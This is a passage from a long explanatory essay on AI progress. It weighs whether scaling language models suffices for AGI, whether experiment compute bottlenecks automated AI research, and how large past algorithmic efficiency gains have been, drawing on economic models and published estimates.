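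Byrnes thinks this method runs mainly in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar units. Nobody knows how it works. Dozens of theories conflict, and none has led to a program with practical uses. He concludes that there is an undiscovered learning method capable of human-level intelligence and more.

One objection is that someone would already have found the method, given how much money is at stake. Byrnes concedes that lucrative technologies rarely stay undiscovered for long, but notes that a few did, including wheels on suitcases. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture that nobody has proved despite a long-standing million-dollar prize, but whose proof may turn out to be short. Similarly, evolution needed an immense search to arrive at the brain, which suggests that the method is hard to find, but it could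 still be simple.

The genome argument is weaker evidence about how much of human ability is learned. A 750-megabyte genome can still hold plenty of built-in knowledge. Babies prefer patterns that look like faces within minutes of birth. Sutskever told Patel that evolution very reliably makes people care about their social standing, but that he knows of no good explanation for how it does this. So the "core" may depend on inborn biases that would be hard to reproduce.

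Even if Byrnes is right about the brain, language models could still succeed, because an inefficient method can work if someone pays for it. A laboratory pays to train a model once and then copies it for every user, whereas every person has to learn to read from the beginning. Byrnes believes that language models will never scale to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field, but he says he won't argue for this in the essay.

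Sample efficiency is essential where examples are scarce. A company has only one set of unwritten habits, and a rare disease has few patients. More spending won't produce more of either, so a model has to learn from a handful of cases or apply skills it learned from other data. Scale can make up for poor sample efficiency here only if training on that other data generalises.

Flapping Airplanes, which Ben Spector founded while a doctoral student at Stanford, is looking for ways to train and run models with less data and compute. Its name refers to the cues that AI should take from nature, according to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*. By October 2026 the company had raised another $1 billion for this work, but Ámbito's *Neolabs* reports that it has yet to sell a product.

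Byrnes guesses that human-level AI could train from scratch on something like one consumer gaming chip, with a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. He thinks that once the new method did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of work. He gives 5 to 25 years for all this to happen, but adds "who knows really". These figures rest on his own views about what the brain computes, and nobody has a working system that could confirm them.

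### Hassabis and the missing ideas

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, takes a middle position. In a podcast that Transformer quotes, he said that existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", and he put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%. His view is close to Altman's, except that Altman thinks a number of medium-sized breakthroughs will be enough.

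Anyone who accepts those odds has good reason to work on both, and the large laboratories do. Google DeepMind announced plans in early 2025 to build large models that simulate the world. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original Transformer paper, to study new network designs.

Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, thinks the missing idea concerns invention. He compares a language model to a net that gets denser with more data but always has small holes. His company, Unreasonable Labs, combines language models with symbolic AI, an older approach in which programs work with explicit concepts and rules. He wants a system that can add new concepts to its stock after training, as he thinks people do. The company says that its system, when asked for a strong, flexible and light 3D-printed sheet, proposed a scaly lattice like a butterfly's wing, and that the design worked.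 But when the reporter for Transformer and her editor gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, it produced something similar that looked passable to them, though neither is an expert. Scientists had also been publishing papers on such lattices for decades. The demonstration therefore gives little reason to think the task needed a new kind of system.

Automated researchers might find the missing ideas, including a way to make continual learning work. Marblestone thinks this is possible but doubts it will happen soon, because he thinks stepping outside the current paradigm will be too hard for models. Byrnes expects language models to help with the discovery only in the way that earlier research tools, such as search engines and programming libraries, did.

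### Stalling and being overtaken

Silver comes closer to predicting that current methods will succeed and then be overtaken by something better than to predicting that they will stall. When he announced his company, he wrote that language, video and code generation would succeed without him. LeCun and Byrnes think language models will fall short of human-level intelligence however far they scale, but the models could keep improving even if that is true.

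Sutskever's position is harder to classify. He told Patel that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", but also that they would keep improving and that the companies using them could earn "stupendous" revenue. He can hold both views partly because he has a more demanding goal, which current methods could miss while still being very useful. He points out that a human isn't an AGI in the usual sense, because any one person lacks most of the knowledge the term implies and has to learn on the job. He wants to build something like a superintelligent 15-year-old, who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor, and he thinks this will take 5 to 20 years.

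Rising test scores are good evidence against a stall, and Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling will stop working any time soon. But the scores are little help in judging whether Silver's approach will eventually do better. Almost any score is also consistent with Sutskever's clarified claim, because he hasn't said what is missing. It would count against his claim if a model of the present kind learned an unfamiliar job from about as much experience as a new employee gets. Byrnes proposes a harder test, in which AI systems would have to found a company and bring it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

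### What the new laboratories have shown

Companies founded to pursue such ideas are now common and are known as neolabs. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 new ones in two years. Fewer than 35% had released anything commercial, and only slightly more than half had published code. None of the companies described here has yet shown a system that rivals the leading language models at general work, though most are too young for that to count heavily against them.

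Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), is among the best funded and most secretive. He founded it with two colleagues in June 2024. By July 2026 it had raised more than $7 billion and released no notable model or paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported an investor's claim that a first model was days away. The newspaper added that the model could apparently update its weights while reading a document, which would be a form of continual learning. This was a rumour, and Singh's late-October account of the company mentions no such release.

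Sutskever thinks AI now has more companies than ideas, and that testing a good idea doesn't take the largest computers. AlexNet ran on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64, which he says equal about two of today's. Patel objected that the Transformer became standard only because it kept working as people gave it more compute. A laboratory with 50 ideas, he said, needs a lot of compute to find the next Transformer among them. Sutskever answered that SSI had enough compute, since its larger rivals use much of theirs to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects.

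In July 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA announced that it had invested in SSI and that access to its newest systems would increase SSI's compute by an order of magnitude (NVIDIA, 2026). "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever told Bloomberg. If he is right about that research, SSI found its idea with modest resources, as he said it could, but still needs much more compute to learn how good the idea is.

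## The case that computing power and experiments set the pace

A third view is that most AI laboratories are usually in Sutskever's position. Their researchers have plenty of ideas, and many of these work in a small model but may not work in a large one. Progress is therefore limited by experiment compute, the computing power a laboratory spends on trying ideas rather than on training the model it will release.

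This view is compatible with either of the other two, because researchers would need experiments both to tune existing methods and to test candidates for a new learning method. It conflicts with the optimists' view mainly over how much AI agents can speed up research. If agents take over the engineering but every experiment still has to run on the same chips, research will speed up much less than engineering does.

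### Where a laboratory's compute goes

According to reports in The Information and The New York Times, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running models for customers. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, as part of a larger cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the period was two years, which puts the full cost at $2 billion. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates research from training, so Epoch AI combined them into a single estimate of $5 billion for research and development compute.

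Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs, which produced the released models. The run for GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, was by far the largest. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI had used 40,000 to 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. For example, 65,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 per hour would cost about $375 million. All the final runs cost roughly $500 million, a tenth of the total.

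Besides experiments in the strict sense, the other 90% paid for generating training data and for training models that OpenAI never released. The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) finds a similar pattern in the stock-market filings of two much smaller Chinese companies. Final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, whose training might have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model, the share falls to about 12%. Companies behind the frontier ought to need fewer experiments, since they can learn from the leaders what works, so final runs should take a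 larger share of their spending. MiniMax's figure fits this, but Z.ai's doesn't.

These are all estimates of spending, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, measured its own chip use while building its Olmo 3 models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that 82.2% of the chip-hours went on development: searches for good settings, failed runs, and comparisons of data mixtures. The share was about 50% for an earlier family of models, and it rose because the newer models go through more stages of training, each of which needs its own trials. Development took 68.5% of the compute for pre-training, where the final run is very large, but 91 to 93% for reinforcement learning. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that final runs for Moshi, a model for spoken conversation, took between 0.9% and 15.5% of the compute, depending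 on the component and the phase of training.

Heavy spending on experiments shows that laboratories value them, but doesn't prove that they are the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues note that in a company that minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity, the percentage by which research effort rises when that input alone rises by 1%. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute accounted for all the rest, 1% more compute would raise research effort by about 0.67%, and 1% more researchers would raise it by about 0.33%. These estimates only hold for small changes. AI agents might multiply research labour by ten or a hundred, which would change the shares.

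The agents also need chips, and a chip that is running an agent can't run an experiment at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months, probably from a very low level. But OpenAI is also buying more chips. Epoch AI puts its commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its compute budget for 2025.

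### What can run side by side

With enough chips, a laboratory can try a hundred settings of a small model in the time it takes to try one. But the updates within a training run have to happen in order, because each starts from the weights the previous one produced, so adding chips shortens a long run only up to a point. Similarly, if a team needs eight two-week trials and has to see each result before designing the next, the work will take at least sixteen weeks however many chips it has.

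In reinforcement learning, the model has to write out its attempts one token at a time before the training program can use them to adjust the weights. For Olmo 3's reasoning models, the attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Morrison and colleagues found that the chips that adjusted the weights sat idle about three quarters of the time, even after considerable engineering work to keep them busy.

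The balance between large and small runs varies by stage. In Moshi's pre-training, 43% of the compute went on runs of more than five GPU-years, the equivalent of 100 GPUs running for about 18 days. In its post-training, 60% went on runs of less than one GPU-year. Small runs are easier to do side by side.

Amdahl's law applies to the time spent waiting for runs. Suppose that a research cycle takes ten weeks. Six of these (60%) are human work, in which the team designs a trial, writes the code and studies the results, and four (40%) are spent waiting for runs. If AI tools make the human work 12 times faster, it takes half a week, but the runs still take four. The whole cycle drops from ten weeks to four and a half:

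speed-up = 1 / (0.6/12 + 0.4) = 1 / 0.45 ≈ 2.2

Even if the human work took no time, the speed-up would be only 2.5-fold. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* similarly estimates that, in actual research, a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes AI progress only about 1.15 times faster. Under the same formula, those figures would fit a cycle in which engineering took about 35% of the time.

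The ten-week example assumes that researchers wait for each run to finish, but in practice they can start another project. A team with enough separate projects could launch a new four-week run every half week. It would then have eight runs going at once and need chips for all eight instead of one, so it would be short of chips rather than time. Working on several projects at once doesn't help with trials that depend on one another.

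### How far researchers can replace chips

The calculation also treats the four weeks of waiting as fixed. A good researcher might find a cheaper trial that answers the same question, in which case research labour would be replacing compute. Economists describe how far one input can replace another with a constant-elasticity production function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one:

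F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is research compute, and L is research labour, whether from people or AI systems. γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. σ is the elasticity of substitution: if researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ%. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The formula is undefined when σ is exactly 1, and its limit, K^γ · L^(1−γ), takes its place.

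The table gives both inputs equal weight and starts each at 1, so effort also starts at 1. Labour then grows while compute stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 50.5 | None |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

When σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L). If K stays at 1, more labour shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first at 0.5, so effort can never reach 2. Going from ten times the labour to a hundred times raises effort only from about 1.82 to 1.98.

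More effort doesn't bring a proportional increase in progress either. Whitfill and Wu calculate the speed at which algorithms improve by raising F to a power λ, which is at most 1 and allows for losses when many researchers work in parallel. If λ were 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, a 3.2-fold increase in effort would make algorithms improve only 1.8 times as fast.

### Two estimates that disagree

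Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how much OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek raised their ratio of compute to staff between 2014 and 2024, as compute became far cheaper relative to researchers. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

They then changed how they measured compute. A trial has to grow along with the largest models if it is to be informative about them, so a fixed amount of compute buys fewer and fewer useful trials. In this version, they replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments that a company can run:

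E = x · (research compute / training compute)

Here x is the benefit of extrapolating from smaller trials. If researchers can predict a full-size result from a trial a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of about zero would make experiments and researchers close to perfect complements.

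The estimates differ because the price of compute and the price of an experiment moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became cheaper, and companies bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their spending, as they would if compute could do some of the researchers' work. But a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, because models grew faster than compute got cheaper. If chips become ten times cheaper while the largest model needs a thousand times more compute, a full-size trial costs a hundred times more. Companies kept paying for experiments as the price rose, and wages still shrank as a share of spending, which is what would happen if researchers couldn't replace experiments.

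The second version has one logical advantage. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of frontier models shouldn't have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. However, there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed a lot.

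Two examples from outside Whitfill and Wu's data suggest that the ratio of development compute to final-run compute varies a good deal. At the Allen Institute, development compute went from roughly equal to final-run compute to more than four times as much. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

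The estimate based on raw compute also depends on the data and method used. It dropped to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only the years from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. A value of 0.89 would make compute and researchers mild complements. The estimate based on frontier experiments stayed near or below zero in every check.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. The best evidence would come from an experiment in which a laboratory gave its teams random amounts of research labour and compute. That would be expensive, so they suggest using AI agents in place of some of the people. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

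### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert agrees that AI systems already help build their successors. But in *Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 Interconnects essay, he argues that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

One source of friction is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss on a test set, while the best researchers get many ideas to work together. Lambert says that over 90% of the challenge of doing post-training well is getting the last 1 to 3% of performance, particularly without damaging the model's other abilities. Agents are also hard to use in large numbers, because copies of similar models tend to come up with similar solutions and people have to direct them. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but not many people can make good use of 30 or 40, and very few could think of 300 tasks a day. Lambert writes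 that the bottleneck will eventually be the intuition of the best few researchers, along with the time it takes to run experiments. People also decide who gets the chips, and he doubts that they will give billions of dollars' worth to agents working entirely on their own.

Much of this concerns a shortage of human judgement rather than of compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a formula for how tightly such a shortage would bind. Suppose that AI systems can do a share α of research tasks and are available in unlimited numbers, while people have to do the rest. Research capacity then can't exceed

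L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the amount of human labour and σ, which is below 1 here, measures how far one task can make up for another. If tasks can't make up for one another at all (σ = 0) and AI can do 60% of them, the limit is 2.5 times what people could do alone, the same as in the ten-week example. If AI can do 90%, the limit is 10 times, or 100 times if σ is 0.5. Lambert could therefore be right that a few people's judgement will be the final bottleneck, and research could still become many times faster before reaching it. A shortage of experiment compute might slow it down sooner.

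Lambert had made a related argument in his 2025 essay on the state of AI progress, a response to *AI 2027*. In that scenario, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI eventually makes AI research a hundred or more times faster. Lambert objected that this could happen only if coding and the efficient use of chips were all that held research back. In his experience, research depends much more on exploring data and acting on hunches. He also thought progress tracked compute too closely for AI systems to sustain it by themselves.

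In a comment on the Interconnects essay, a reader who found *AI 2027* aggressive but plausible argued that its forecast doesn't rely on automated coding alone. According to the reader, superhuman coders in the scenario make research about five times faster, though the reader expected closer to three. The larger gains come from later systems that are better than people at all of AI research, including the messy work with data and the search for new paradigms.

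Systems like these could get far more out of the same compute. They might drop weak ideas before testing them, design smaller trials, catch bugs before a run starts, or stop failing runs early. In Patel's example, a laboratory has 50 ideas and only one is a winner. If better judgement cut the list to ten without losing the winner, the laboratory could find it with a fifth of the compute. Better researchers might also learn more from small trials, which would raise x in the formula for near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu's data can't show how far x could rise, because the data come from a time when people did nearly all the research.

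Each of these gains has a limit, as the tuning of low-level code does. Denain and Wu assume that pre-training uses 15 to 35% of the chips' top speed, and note that experiments tend to use even less because of failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. Lambert agrees that agents will make better use of the chips. But if experiments now run at 20% of top speed, even perfect use would allow only five times as many.

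*AI 2027* itself makes a large allowance for limits of this kind. In the figures the reader quotes, a company uses a fifth of its compute to run 200,000 AI researchers at 40 times human speed. That is equivalent to about eight million people, or 2,000 times the labour of a laboratory with 4,000 researchers, yet research goes only about 25 times faster. The reader and Lambert both think extra labour brings diminishing returns, but they disagree about how steeply the returns fall.

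Lambert suggested watching how laboratories divide their compute between research and customers. He argued that if a little more research compute could bring extremely rapid progress, laboratories would make serving customers a much lower priority. OpenAI spent nearly three times as much on research and development compute in 2024 as on serving customers. A sustained fall in that ratio would support his argument, although strong customer demand could also cause it.

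Some evidence from inside a laboratory suggests that compute is not yet a hard limit. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data to another 12 months of progress. However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion, and thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

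## Where past efficiency gains came from

Training a language model to a given level of performance takes far less compute today than it did ten years ago. Progress could stall until someone has another large idea if one or two such ideas produced most of that reduction, but laboratories can expect to keep finding improvements if it came from hundreds of small ones.

### Measuring what compute does not explain

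Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency indirectly, by picking a level of performance and comparing how much training compute models from different years needed to reach it. If a model matches one from two years earlier with a quarter of the compute, efficiency has risen fourfold in two years. This figure covers everything other than compute that improved the result, including new network designs, cleaner data and better-chosen settings.

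In 2024, Anson Ho of Epoch AI and several colleagues applied this idea to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold reduction each year. Over the whole period, it fell by a factor of about 22,000.

Ho has since described the weaknesses of such estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Laboratories often keep their training compute secret, and most benchmarks become too easy too soon to track a long trend. The 2024 calculation also assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. But the laboratories with the most compute may also have the best methods, and the two effects are hard to separate in the data. Parker Whitfill, one of the economists who studied compute bottlenecks, argued that correcting for this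 might cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

Comparing individual models can give absurd estimates of efficiency gains. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to solve the benchmark problem by combining 38 tests into a single capability score. They then assumed that

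capability = k · ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much compute helps and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. But the result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold fall and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one. A smaller k credits compute with less of the improvement and leaves more for everything else.

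The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly later models match a level that others have already reached. The median of its trend lines is 16-fold a year, rather than the 60-fold in the title, and its overall forecast for the following year is 20-fold.

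| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's team, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95% interval, with updated data) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (across Llama families) |
| MIRI, 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80% interval) |
| Ho's personal guess in the Epoch AI essay, 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |

Ho intends his guess to cover all of training, while the other figures mostly reflect pre-training because laboratories publish little about the compute they use afterwards. He concludes that efficiency probably improves several-fold a year, but he doesn't trust any particular number.

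### Removing one innovation at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small Transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

Most components made little difference. A newer way of representing word order cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44. Rescaling the numbers before each layer's calculation instead of after it cut compute by a factor of 1.87, and using the AdamW optimiser instead of plain stochastic gradient descent cut it by a factor of 1.67. A newer activation function, the non-linear step inside each layer, cut it by a factor of 1.17. Different schedules for shrinking the updates during training changed the result by less than 5%.

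Multiplying such factors together overstates the total. When the team reverted four components to their older forms at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, not the 3.55 times predicted from the separate tests. They compare the separate tests to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, and a tester would attribute the whole loss in performance to the engine.

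The same thing happened when the team compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language before 2017. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. Some changes were too hard to test at this size, so the team took estimates from other papers: 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 to explain.

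### Gains that grow with scale

A test at one small scale can't detect a method whose advantage grows with compute. Suppose that reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.05 under an old method and −0.06 under a new one, and that the two are equally good at some level of compute, C₀. Let c be the new method's compute as a multiple of C₀, and c′ the amount the old method needs to match it. Then

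c′^(−0.05) = c^(−0.06), so c′ = c^1.2

and the old method needs c^0.2 times as much compute as the new one. At a million times C₀, that is 10^1.2, a saving of about 16-fold. At a trillion times C₀, it is 10^2.4, or about 250-fold. The new method is the same at both points, yet anyone tracking efficiency over time would record a large improvement. Gundlach and colleagues hold the old method's compute fixed when they measure a gain, which would give 10-fold and 100-fold at the same two multiples.

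Below C₀, the new method needs more compute than the old one, about four times as much at a thousandth of C₀. A team that tested it only on small models would probably drop it.

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million weights and fitted a scaling law relating loss to compute for each design. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a Transformer with older components and 0.093 for the modern Transformer, so refinements since 2017 had hardly changed the slope. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The fitted curves imply a gap of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels.

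The other scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most additional compute to make models larger. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times larger and use about 1.9 times the text. In 2022, the Chinchilla study, named after its model, found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate, so ten times the compute would mean about 3.2 times as much of each. Kaplan's team made the mistake partly because it worked with small models, where the two rules give similar results.

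Gundlach and colleagues calculated this second gain from published formulas instead of measuring it. They also assumed that developers followed Kaplan's rule until the correction, although for many models the rule used is not public.

### How much one idea explains

Switching from LSTMs to Transformers gives a 352-fold gain when extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets. Rebalancing model size and data multiplies that by 3.7, and everything else the team counted multiplies it by another 2.6. The combined gain is 3,360-fold, allowing for rounding.

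Because the gains multiply, the team used logarithms to calculate each one's share of the progress. On this measure, the Transformer's 352-fold gain accounts for 72% of the 3,360-fold total, and adding the rebalancing brings the share to 88%. The 22,000-fold estimate is still 6.5 times larger than that total. The team suggests that better data, better tokenisation, untested innovations or errors in its exponents could explain the difference.

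All this rests on a long extrapolation from a small experiment that took three days on eight chips. Ho points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, while the 2023 budget is more than 100,000 times larger. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% wider or narrower, and the curves still matched the measurements at 10^16 operations, the total could range from 485 to 35,860. The Transformer and the rebalancing would still account for most of it. The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers but few have tried to do the same for LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap.

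The first version of the study, from November 2025, estimated a 21,400-fold efficiency gain by extrapolating to the larger compute budgets of 2025. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organisation Forethought, compares that figure with the 155-fold gain the same innovations would have given if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations. Most of that smaller gain would have come from the Transformer. Forethought also thinks the study may understate how much the gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, but one paper that Forethought cites estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and another estimates 20-fold at 10^20, and in both the gain keeps growing with compute.

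The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. In a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers that all use the same method, efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers if the study's constant twofold gain is used. Since only the scale changes, a forecaster who projects the 63% forward is assuming that compute will keep growing.

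### Byrnes's breakdown

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) uses the first version of the study to argue that people have badly overestimated how fast training methods improve. He admits that he has never trained a language model and wrote the essay quickly, so his numbers are an informed outsider's guesses.

He estimates that changes to the core learning method since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself, have improved efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He allows for a gain of up to 3-fold from mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5-fold from five smaller components combined, and another 2-fold from tricks that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test.

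Byrnes thinks other gains can't keep compounding. Researchers switched from LSTMs to Transformers once, though the benefit of that switch has grown with compute. They also corrected Kaplan's scaling rule once. He thinks the mistake lasted two years because it cost little until training runs became huge, and because finding it took many expensive runs.

He uses "optimizations" narrowly, to mean work that fits the software to particular chips. This can make a careless first version perhaps 20 times faster, but the chips' top speed limits the gain. Much of the work also only prevents losses in efficiency as laboratories connect more chips. According to published figures collected by a commenter on the essay, training runs achieved 30% of top speed on a single chip in 2019 and 38 to 43% on 16,000 chips in 2024.

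Data improvements are a separate category. They include paying experts to write training material, filtering out bad text, and distillation, in which a large model produces material for training a smaller one. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the fall in the compute needed to run a model of a given quality. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts that fall at about threefold a year, as Byrnes quotes it. This estimate is for running models, so it is little guide to how efficiently laboratories train their largest ones.

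He thinks techniques that let models handle long documents are probably very important, but he doesn't know how to quantify their effect. He doesn't count reinforcement learning or the handling of images as efficiency gains, because they mainly let models do new things. One commenter disagreed, pointing out that a smaller model trained with reinforcement learning can match a larger one trained without it, which is how people usually define an efficiency gain.

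To check his account, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model by Karpathy that performs as well as GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggests this reduction could be the product of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from fitting the software to the chips, and 8-fold from better data. He chose these figures to show that his account is possible and didn't measure them.

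By contrast, Amodei guessed in a 2025 essay, which Byrnes quotes, that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes about 2-fold, and very occasionally about 10-fold. Byrnes suspects that Amodei is counting some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and problems connecting them cut its use of each chip from 60% of top speed to 40%. If its engineers get back to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, although an outsider would see only more chips. Amodei knows far more than Byrnes about what laboratories do, but he published no list of improvements that others could check.

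### Better data and small steps

Beren Millidge argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for whatever compute doesn't explain. Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models with different combinations of the two. At 10^19 operations, the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 compared with the oldest, and the newest model recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

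Combining the newest data with the newest recipe gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold, so here too the gains overlap when measured in compute.

Patel and Han doubt that the ranking would hold for frontier models. A small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also scored their models on fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests and used no material written by paid experts or generated by other models. And they don't think work on model design was valuable mainly for saving compute. Much of it kept large training runs from failing or running out of memory, a benefit that wouldn't show up when training small models.

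Differences in results between laboratories are also hard to explain. The commenter who collected the chip figures noted that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute, and suspected that better methods were the reason. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books. Neither could determine which explained the result, because the models differed in both methods and training data.

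The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, avoids this problem by keeping the data the same. Since 2024, contestants have tried to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight chips, and they publish the details of every record. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach finds that most records improved on the previous one by a modest factor. Changes to the network design contributed the most. Measured from 2019, the total gain is about 1.6-fold a year.

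The speedrun suggests that small improvements may add up to more than the laboratory tests showed. For 2019 to 2023, Gundlach's earlier study implies a 2.85-fold gain at this scale, but the speedrun's average rate implies a 6.77-fold gain. Gundlach thinks the study probably missed some innovations. He also thinks some speedrun tricks won't work on larger models, and that contestants have tuned their methods to this one target.

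Gundlach is more sceptical than Patel and Han about how much data quality contributed. He estimates that better text alone gave a 2- to 4-fold gain over a similar period. The original GPT-2 was probably trained on the same text about ten times. Avoiding that repetition and choosing the right amount of text may have helped more than improving the text itself.

### What each view can claim

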